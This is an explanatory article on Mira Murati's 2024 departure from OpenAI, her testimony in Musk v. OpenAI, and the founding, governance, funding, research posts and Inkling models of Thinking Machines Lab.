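# Mira Murati's departure from OpenAI and the founding of Thinking Machines Lab

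## The three OpenAI departures of September 2024

On 25 September 2024, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph announced that they were leaving OpenAI. Murati was its chief technology officer, McGrew its chief research officer and Zoph a vice president of research. Five months later, Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab, with Zoph as a co-founder. The reasons the three left are still disputed. Anonymous colleagues cited rushed product launches and grudges from an earlier boardroom fight, while Murati has always said that she left to do something of her own.

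### OpenAI before the departures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2024 it was a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day (Anthropic and Google DeepMind are others). To raise the large sums that training requires, OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit's board still controlled, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion. The staff grew from fewer than 800 people in November 2023 to close to 1,800 less than a year later, according to *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). Many of the newcomers came from large technology companies rather than from AI research.

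Murati grew up in Albania and worked at Tesla before she joined OpenAI in 2018. She became chief technology officer in 2022 and ran much of the company's daily business. McGrew helped lead the research organisation. Zoph ran post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, partly by training it on human feedback, and makes its answers safer. Because this stage normally ends before a model's release, a hurried launch strains the post-training team most.

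### The crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and named Murati interim chief executive. The directors wrote in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati said at a staff meeting that day that the board had told her 12 hours in advance. The other executives said they had learned of the firing only from the announcement, and some of Altman's supporters thought she should have warned him.

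Murati was interim chief executive for a few days before the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Meanwhile, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned five days after his firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A law firm that the new board hired concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that nothing he had done made his removal necessary.

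Murati's role in Altman's firing was in dispute months before she resigned. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that she had written Altman a memo criticising his leadership and had taken the same concerns to the board, contributing to its decision to fire him. Murati denied through a lawyer that she had approached the board to get him fired. She told staff that individual directors had contacted her and that she had given them "feedback" Altman had already heard from her directly. When she left, Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* reported that she had called the story an attempt by the old board to "scapegoat" her.

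### 25 September 2024

Murati was the first to announce her departure. She told staff, and then the public on X, that she was leaving to create "the time and space to do my own exploration". She thanked Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for their trust and promised to help with the handover. According to *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024), she did not mention where she was going or when her last day would be. Altman replied warmly and promised details of the transition soon.

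Hours later McGrew and Zoph shared their own notes, and Altman confirmed both exits in a message to staff that he also posted on X. He wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably" (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, Associated Press). Altman also gave six people new roles in the message. Mark Chen became senior vice president of research, leading the research organisation with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Joshua Achiam became head of mission alignment, a post Maginative (2024) described as keeping the company's culture and operations in line with its goals. Altman, who had largely left technical matters to others, would oversee the technical staff himself for the time being.

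Altman said he learned of Murati's decision only on the morning of the announcement, and that she told him she was announcing it at once because it would otherwise leak, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI Rocked by Executive Exits in Midst of Fundraising Effort* (2024). He wrote that the company then chose to announce all three exits together to make the handover smooth. If that is right, the shared date reflects a decision about publicity and is poor evidence of a joint plan. But this is Altman's account, and he had investors to reassure. Zoph's later move to Murati's company fits a plan the two already had in September about as well as it fits an offer she made him afterwards.

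The investors mattered because OpenAI was trying to raise about $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. It was also preparing to end the nonprofit's control of the for-profit arm and remove the cap on investors' returns. Some former staff objected publicly. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned in May, wrote that she had joined partly because of nonprofit control and the profit cap. Kahn and colleagues quote her but report no such complaint from Murati, McGrew or Zoph.

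The three also left a company that had been losing senior people all year. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to fire Altman and then regretted it, left in May. Days later Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, another co-founder, went to Anthropic in August, the month Brockman began a sabbatical. Only three of the 11 founders remained, including Brockman (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). The Wall Street Journal put the year's losses at more than 20 researchers and executives, according to Slashdot's summary, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*.

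### What colleagues and reporters said about motive

Farewell notes are weak evidence of why anyone leaves a job. A person close to Murati told The Washington Post that she was still discussing the terms of her exit when she posted hers, which gave her good reason to be gracious. Zoph opened his note by calling the decision very difficult and his time at OpenAI incredible. But Leike, a senior researcher, had openly criticised the company when he left four months earlier, so the politeness was at least partly a choice.

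The most detailed reporting from the time, by Kahn and colleagues, draws on interviews with current and former employees who asked for anonymity because they feared breaching nondisclosure agreements. They described two hurried launches, including that of GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images, in May 2024. OpenAI presented it one day before an event where it expected Google to announce a rival product. Safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. One source said that a researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might exceed OpenAI's own limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI replied that the later, higher scores came from a flaw in the tests and that the model's "medium" rating was correct. It also said that it had chosen the launch date based on its own safety process, not Google's schedule.

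The second launch was o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI released less than two weeks before the resignations. One source said that many of the teams under Murati thought it was not ready, and that Altman overruled them because he wanted to impress investors. Zoph's post-training team was still refining the model after its release. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, responded that the company had tested o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

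It seems well established that OpenAI was under strain. The Washington Post had separately reported in July that members of the safety team felt the company had rushed the GPT-4o tests, and OpenAI called that launch "stressful", though it denied cutting corners. The evidence that this strain led Murati to resign is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues wrote only that the pressures "seem to have taken a toll" on her. She was also dealing with complaints about Brockman's habit of joining projects uninvited and with talk that Altman thought her disloyal. Her spokesperson denied that burnout or management trouble had played any part, and said she felt it was the right time to go after some "big wins".

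Murati's record on product launches also makes it hard to read her exit as a protest over safety. When the safety teams begged her for more time on GPT-4o, she told them the date could not move. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the objections of the commercial teams. This record suggests that she was caught between the two groups.

Only one named source describes a dispute involving Zoph. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who stayed, wrote in a post about the departures that he and Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". This conflict over computing power happened earlier in the model's development, and Zaremba did not connect it to Zoph's departure. The same reporting mentions no quarrel over models or resources involving McGrew.

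### Murati's testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Murati testified about Altman in a lawsuit unrelated to her resignation. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its first years, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose for profit. His lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's honesty, and on 6 May 2026 the court in Oakland, California, played Murati's recorded deposition.

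Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" and would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A later Bloomberg story, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), applies the remark to Musk, which looks like a mistake. When a lawyer asked whether by autumn 2023 she had found Altman candid with her, she answered, "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). She agreed that Altman had undermined her as technology chief and set executives against one another.

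Her most specific charge concerned the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews new models before release. Altman told her that the legal department had decided a certain GPT model did not need to go through it. Asked under oath whether that was true, she said no. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, found that his account did not match Altman's, and sent the model through the board to be safe. The model was therefore reviewed, and her complaint was that her chief executive had made a false statement to her. Peters used the word "lied", but the mismatch between the two accounts does not establish whether Altman lied or had misunderstood his lawyers.

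Murati described her criticism as "completely management related". She also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, that she had pressed the directors to justify his firing more fully, and that the firing had put the company at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer named Murati, Sutskever and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, and he attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Neither account includes an answer from him on the safety board episode.

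On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year limit. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jury never reached the merits, as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so no court has ruled on whether Murati's description of Altman is accurate.

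The trial documents also caused some trouble for Murati. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, published in The Verge, Field (2026) wrote that they "mostly confuse her own story". By some accounts, Murati had given Sutskever screenshots and other material for the 52-page memo he sent to the board, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Yet once Altman was out, Murati exchanged 78 texts with him over 14 hours about getting him back, and her signature was the first on the employees' letter. Toner said that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

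Field is partly right. The documents weaken Murati's account of herself as someone who only answered directors' questions. They do much less to weaken her complaints about Altman, and one exhibit supports them. In a document from September 2022, more than a year before the crisis, she told him that "constant panic" and shifting priorities were causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly instead of letting her hear of them from others. A person can also think a chief executive manages badly and still believe that firing him overnight, with no plan for what comes next, will wreck the company.

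### Murati's own explanation for leaving

All of this testimony concerns 2023 and earlier. In their accounts of the deposition, Reuters, Peters, Field and Harrison Dupré report nothing from Murati about why she resigned ten months after the crisis. Harrison Dupré writes that Altman's return set off a chain of departures, including Murati's, but that is the journalist's inference.

On 4 June 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Murati whether she had been running towards something or away from something when she left OpenAI. Murati replied that she was "running towards something" once she "figured out what the thing was", according to the transcript *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She said she had come to hold a strong view of how people ought to develop AI, and that a new company let her build around it.

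Her answer matches her 2024 note, including the admission that she did not yet know what she would do. It is also what one would expect from a chief executive presenting a product, and she did not explain what had kept her from acting on that view at OpenAI, where she ran the technology. When Chang asked whether people should trust Altman, she said that governance should not depend on one person. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* (2026) treated this as a sidestep. Her sworn complaints make it plausible that working under Altman had worn her out, but she has never said that this is why she left, and her spokesperson denied it at the time.

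The case for a protest is weaker still for Zoph, who went back to work at OpenAI in January 2026.

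## How Thinking Machines Lab was founded, and for what purpose

Murati left OpenAI without announcing a plan, and she may not have had a detailed one. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by October 2024 she was in talks to raise more than $100 million. According to Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, people close to her saw no clear product vision at that stage. She was focused on hiring researchers, mainly from OpenAI. One former OpenAI employee explained her appeal by saying, "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." That complaint fits the hurried launches of 2024, but it comes from one unnamed person and is better evidence of why others might follow Murati than of why she left.

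### The team

John Schulman took the least direct route to the new company, moving first to Anthropic in August 2024. He had co-founded OpenAI, helped lead its post-training team and headed its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. In a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2025), he said he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" (CRN, *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*). His account makes it harder to read the 2024 departures as a revolt over safety, since it is nearly the opposite of Leike's complaint three months earlier.

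Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. On 6 February 2025 Fortune reported, citing two anonymous sources, that he was joining Murati. The next day he posted that he had left Anthropic the week before, according to Silicon UK's *Mira Murati AI Startup Launches With Some Familiar Faces*. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* summarised his reason for leaving as a new opportunity. That is too general to show whether he joined the new lab because of his interest in alignment or mainly to work with former colleagues again.

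Lilian Weng worked at OpenAI from February 2018 to November 2024 and rose to vice president of research and safety, leading a team on AI safety, according to The Org's *Lilian Weng*. She left about two months after Murati and became a co-founder of the new company in January 2025. The other five co-founders were Murati, Zoph, Schulman, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch. Metz and Tulloch had worked on training infrastructure and evaluation at OpenAI.

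Murati presented the company on 18 February 2025, with herself as chief executive, Zoph as chief technology officer and Schulman as chief scientist. The announced team had 29 members, including her. Reports differ on how many came from OpenAI. Goldman wrote "at least seven", which matches the number of people whose former OpenAI jobs the article mentions. A Reuters report in TechCentral put the share at roughly two-thirds of a team of about 30, without listing names. Silicon Republic's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches AI start-up* (2025) gave "about 20", and Contrary Research later wrote 20. Goldman's figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict the others, and 20 is probably closer to the truth. However, the three higher figures may all come from one estimate, because two-thirds of 30 is 20.

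### What the launch statement promised

In its launch statement, Thinking Machines Lab identified three problems. Scientists' understanding of frontier AI systems lags behind their capabilities. Knowledge of how to train these systems is concentrated in a few top laboratories, which limits public debate and makes it harder for people to use AI well. Users also still find the systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values.

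The lab said it would publish its work, build models that people could customise, and design AI that works alongside people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". Axios described Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, as more single-minded about building AI more powerful than humans. But Murati's lab also promised models at the frontier in science and programming, and called model intelligence the "cornerstone" of its work.

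The lab committed to preventing misuse of its released models while leaving users as much freedom as possible. It also promised to share methods for building safe systems, and to help outside alignment researchers by sharing code, datasets and model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave). It expected to learn about safety largely by testing and monitoring systems in use. The statement contains no criticism of OpenAI.

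The people who complained that knowledge was concentrated held much of it themselves. Murati hired about 20 of them, which brought that knowledge to one more company. Whether it spread further depended on how much the lab would publish.

### The argument for many different AIs

In its launch statement, Thinking Machines Lab largely assumed that people should be able to reshape AI for themselves. It explained its reasoning in July 2026 in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*.

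The lab's argument starts from the know-how that a chef uses to work out a recipe or a shopkeeper uses to rearrange a display. Outsiders cannot easily read this knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit, and it changes with each day's results. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that such local, fleeting knowledge is scattered among people. The lab concludes that central planners fail however intelligent they are, because the knowledge never reaches them, and that one central AI would fail for the same reason. It makes exceptions for fields such as chess and mathematics, where someone can state the goal completely and no information is hidden. Elsewhere, the lab argues, people should shape an AI where they use it and keep doing so as their knowledge changes. They can do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own data.

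The lab is also concerned about who sets the values of AI models. Today a handful of companies decide how the models behave, and each uses its previous flagship model to generate training data for the next one and to grade it, so traits pass from model to model and reach every user. The lab warns that any single source of values, even a well-run one, becomes "a locus of power to be captured". It shares a concern raised by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that if AI does most of the valuable work, governments and companies will no longer depend on people's labour and will lose a reason to care what people want.

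The lab argues that users who want a model to reflect their values need to alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Prompts, in its view, change a model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits, and a central model that prompts could change deeply would be open to repeated attack. Alignment would then be a property of a population of AIs, developed in different places, that disagree, compete and learn from one another.

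The argument about tacit knowledge is persuasive for kitchens and shops but less so for office work. A model can learn how a firm works from documents or corrections without changing its weights, and the lab offers no evidence that fine-tuning works better. The lab also expects models to keep completing longer software tasks on their own, which suggests that tacit knowledge limits them less in some kinds of work than in others.

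The part about values relies on traits passing from one model to the next, but traits would then also pass from a base model to everything that customers build on it. If a thousand companies fine-tuned Inkling, the lab's own family of models, their models would all reflect choices made at Thinking Machines Lab. The result would be more varied than one model for everybody, but much less varied than AIs "raised in different places". Few organisations can afford to train a strong model from scratch.

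The lab raises the objection that anyone who can profoundly reshape a model can reshape it for harm. It quotes John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that technology's useful and harmful sides lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs". It replies that keeping people safe takes continuous judgment, and that it will do research towards safer models "without taking away ownership", but it does not say how.

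If many organisations give their models slightly different values, some of their mistakes may offset one another, and nobody can take control of all the models at once. But this variety does not undo the damage if a single user trains away a model's refusal to help build a weapon. A company that hosts the fine-tuning can watch for this and cut the user off, but it can do neither once the user has downloaded the weights. The lab recommends full ownership, which includes having the weights.

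The lab's published theory of why everyone needs customisation can also be read commercially, since the lab sells customisation. The lab argues that its incentives are sound because it profits when customers stay distinctive. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) says that the company gives away its model weights and charges for the computing that customers use to train and adapt models. The theory may still be right, but results from customers would be stronger evidence than the analogy with Hayek.

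### Interaction models

If the knowledge that matters is in people's heads, an AI needs a good way to get it from them. The lab considers the usual method, typing into a text box and waiting a long time for a reply, too narrow and too slow. Its alternative is a type of system it calls an interaction model.

Murati explained the idea to Chang in the June 2026 interview, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*. Present chatbots take turns with the user. While the models work on an answer, she said, it is "almost like they're deaf and blind", and while the user talks, they don't pick up on how the user is talking. An interaction model continuously takes in audio, video and text and produces output, in 200-millisecond slices, so it can register a pause, be interrupted, or speak while the user is speaking. The lab builds this ability into the model instead of adding separate software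 around an ordinary chatbot, and expects the ability to improve as the model becomes more intelligent.

In the same interview, Murati acknowledged that autonomous AI is "quite a fast way" to make progress, because it does not depend on the messiness of human experience. She is pursuing the other path because she thinks good tools change what people are able to think about. Her example was arithmetic, which is very hard in Roman numerals but easy enough for a child in modern ones.

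The lab published a research preview in May 2026 and planned another for later in the year, but much of the underlying research had yet to be done. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers $100,000 grants, plus $25,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The company wanted them to work on problems such as how to measure real-time interaction fairly, how to steer an AI agent in the middle of a long task, and how to detect a dangerous request across speech, video and text in time to respond. Such detection is harder than screening a typed message before answering it.

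Interaction models serve only half of the lab's programme. They give users more say over a task while it is under way, but they do not by themselves spread control over a model's values, since one company still trains the model. Spreading that control depends on fine-tuning and on releasing weights.

### Money and control

Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, according to The Daily Upside. Such corporations are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns.

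In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion, far more than the $100 million under discussion in October 2024. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares. Reports give the company's valuation as either $10 billion or $12 billion; the lower figure excludes the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* reported that late that year the company sought up to $5 billion more at a valuation of at least $50 billion. Those talks failed, which The Next Web attributed partly to co-founders leaving. Murati told Chang in June that a new lab goes through the usual volatility of a start-up in a shorter time, according to The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI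 industry* (2026).

In March 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia, already a shareholder, invested again without disclosing the amount. The lab agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's forthcoming chips from early 2027, about the power that 750,000 homes use, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) reported that the hardware will cost the lab billions of dollars.

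In September 2026, reports appeared that Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise money at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first put the round at $1 billion or more, with the existing investor Accel in talks to lead. It later raised the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, and The Next Web traced the detail to Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. Revenue estimates ranged from just over $100 million a year to several hundred million, which put the valuation between 80 and 400 times revenue. The company was still preparing the round in early November, according to Statsenko (2026), on the Russian business site RB.RU. The lab objects to the concentration of AI, but it relies heavily on Nvidia for its chips and, if the deal closes, will also rely on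 it for much of its capital.

Control within the company is even more concentrated. The Information reported in 2025, based on documents sent to potential investors, that the seed terms gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. With four other directors, for example, she would cast five of the nine votes. Founders of sought-after start-ups often hold extra voting power, but The Information called this much unusual. The Next Web wrote in September 2026 that she still had the final say on major corporate decisions. She can therefore decide how the board weighs public benefit against profit.

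These terms are hard to reconcile with her remark to Chang that governance should not depend on one person. Murati said that well-intentioned people make mistakes and misjudge the consequences of their decisions, so "morality is not everything", and she wanted more attention to checks and balances and transparent decision-making. Her own board is a weak check by that standard, because it can advise but not overrule her.

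The crisis of November 2023 may explain the arrangement. Murati told Chang that OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded if she had not acted. That experience gave her reason to want protection from her own directors, although she argues against this kind of protection.

Her partial answer is to put the check outside the company. She told Chang that involving many people in decisions about AI means sharing knowledge and tools with them, and that this was part of the reason for her lab's more open approach. Releasing weights does limit her power, since neither she nor her investors can take them back, but she still decides what the lab trains and what it releases.

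## What the lab promised to share and what it has released

In its launch statement of February 2025, Thinking Machines Lab wrote, "We plan to frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code." On safety, it pledged to share "best practices and recipes" and "code, datasets, and model specs". By November 2026 the lab had published several solid pieces of research, some useful code and the weights of two large models, but had disclosed very little about its training data. The safety material it shared was mainly a release policy, summaries of tests and credits for outside researchers.

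### The research blog

The first post on Connectionism, the lab's research blog, appeared on 10 September 2025, almost seven months after the promise. Three more had appeared by 27 October. The lab then posted nothing there until 11 May 2026, when it presented its interaction models, according to a July listing of the blog in Browserless' *Explore Thinking Machines Blog (Connectionism)* (2026). Zoph and other senior staff left during that gap, and their departures may partly explain it.

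By November 2026 the blog had at least seven posts, including five technical ones. The other two, the July essay on the lab's purpose and a later post on releasing weights, argue about policy. Four of the technical posts came out within seven weeks, so "frequently" fairly describes that autumn but not the 21 months as a whole. The lab gives its posts a formal citation and a permanent identifier, as a journal would, so they partly stand in for the promised papers.

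### Why the same question gets different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's first post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by Horace He and colleagues, explains why a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even when its settings should rule this out, and shows how to prevent it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

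The problem starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The researchers added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The researchers pointed out that a model producing an answer normally uses no operations whose order depends on which of a graphics chip's parallel processors finishes first. When a chip repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results agree to the last bit. Many engineers had attributed differences between runs to these processors, which might finish their shares of a sum in a different order each time.

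The actual cause is the varying size of the batches in which a server processes many users' prompts together. The programs that do the arithmetic divide up their sums differently for large and small batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Adding numbers in a different order gives slightly different probabilities, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is ranked higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers then diverge.

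To measure the effect, the team gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

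The fix is to make each program add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the team used one fixed procedure for all batches, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard software. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, was harder because the software splits long texts among processors to save time. The team fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. A text of 1,000 tokens, for example, always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

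The fix made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention step. A company serving millions of users would hesitate to accept answers that take about 60% longer, but a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment exactly may not mind.

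The team also tried the fix in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. Small differences in arithmetic between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model can destabilize training. In the lab's experiment, uncorrected training collapsed partway through, while training with identical arithmetic remained stable. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse, so the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer identical arithmetic, which is slower.

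The lab released its code, except for one change to the attention step that it promised to contribute later. Within two weeks, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, had used the lab's work to build a reproducible mode, which they described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). This is good evidence that publishing helped people outside the company. The fix does not remove every source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answers.

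### Cheaper training, and Tinker

Two other posts from autumn 2025 describe cheaper ways to train models. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, whereas low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves them unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. In the lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets and in reinforcement learning, but falls behind when a dataset holds more information than the added numbers can store. The model-sharing company Hugging Face published instructions, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, for reproducing the lab's results.

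Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one scores every token, which gives more information than a single score for the whole answer. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that the method matched reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing. Alibaba's researchers had used the method earlier, and the lab reproduced their training recipe.

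The lab itself used on-policy distillation in training Inkling-Small, and its fine-tuning service, Tinker, uses LoRA. It was therefore sharing techniques that had commercial value to it, although it had invented neither.

Tinker, the lab's first product, is a fine-tuning service that launched on 1 October 2025. Fine-tuning a large model normally takes a cluster of graphics chips and engineers who can keep it running. Tinker's customers supply the data and write the training procedure, and the lab runs the job on its own machines. The first models on offer came from Meta and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. Tinker uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps each customer's changes separate from the original weights, so many customers can share one copy of a model.

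The service is closed, but the lab published a companion toolkit, the Tinker Cookbook, as open-source code. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the toolkit simplifies more than half a dozen common kinds of fine-tuning, and that early users of Tinker included researchers at Stanford University and the AI safety lab Redwood Research. About a month after the launch, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* grants announcement offered $250 in credits for each student in a class and research grants starting at $5,000. Tinker fulfils much of the lab's promise of AI that people can customise, because it lets people without a cluster change a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, though they still depend on the company that hosts the model.

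### The Inkling models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. The developer may not have published the training data or the training code.

The lab has announced three Inkling models. Each is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters (its weights) to process each token. The table therefore gives both the total number of parameters and the number active per token.

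| Model | Launch | Total parameters | Active parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | Weights and Tinker on the same day |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion | Preview on 15 July, weights on 30 July |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion | Tinker first, weights planned for the following week |

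Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) presents the company's first model, Inkling, as a good base for fine-tuning but "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The results in the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) support that assessment. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7%, compared with 40.1% for the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

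Few people can run Inkling on their own equipment, because the full version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and a compressed version needs four. Inkling-Small is more practical, since its compressed version fits on one, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the smaller model beat Inkling on reasoning and coding tests but has less factual knowledge.

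Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on an index that combines many tests, 18 points more than its predecessor, Inkling-Small, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). If the lab released its weights, it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. It also generates about four times as much text per task as Inkling-Small. The strongest closed models remain ahead. On 69 problems that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, it solved 54 on average and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

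### Training data and the licence

The lab has disclosed almost nothing about the contents of its training data. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs, and that the accompanying data document had "almost nothing of interest in it" (Willison (2026), in *Inkling*). That document, the lab's *Training Data Documentation*, describes general practices and is not specific to any one model.

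Thinking Machines Lab disclosed slightly more in its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a form that the European Union requires. It named one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. When asked for the most relevant websites it had crawled, the lab listed only categories, such as academic and code-related content. When asked which AI models had generated any synthetic data, it answered "internal models and third party models". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that one of them was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

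The lab had ordinary commercial reasons not to publish a full list of Inkling's training data. The list would help competitors, and the lab acknowledges that some of the material may be under copyright. But withholding it weakens the lab's argument that open weights make a developer's choices "inspectable". People who download Inkling and study its behavior still cannot trace a bias to the data that caused it.

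The model card lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose if they keep certain notices. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) adds conditions that make the model less open than that licence suggests. Anyone who downloads the weights agrees to the policy, which also covers modified versions and which the lab may change at any time. It prohibits abuses such as weapons development and fraud, as well as some uses that can be lawful, including automated decisions that affect a person's rights in employment or housing.

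A user on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, complained that the two sets of terms conflict and asked the lab either to state the extra terms clearly or to drop the Apache label. Someone else posted an unofficial copy there, *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, and treats the policy as separate from the licence. They noted that the lab's original repository had no separate licence or notice file, which left it unclear whether the licence includes the policy.

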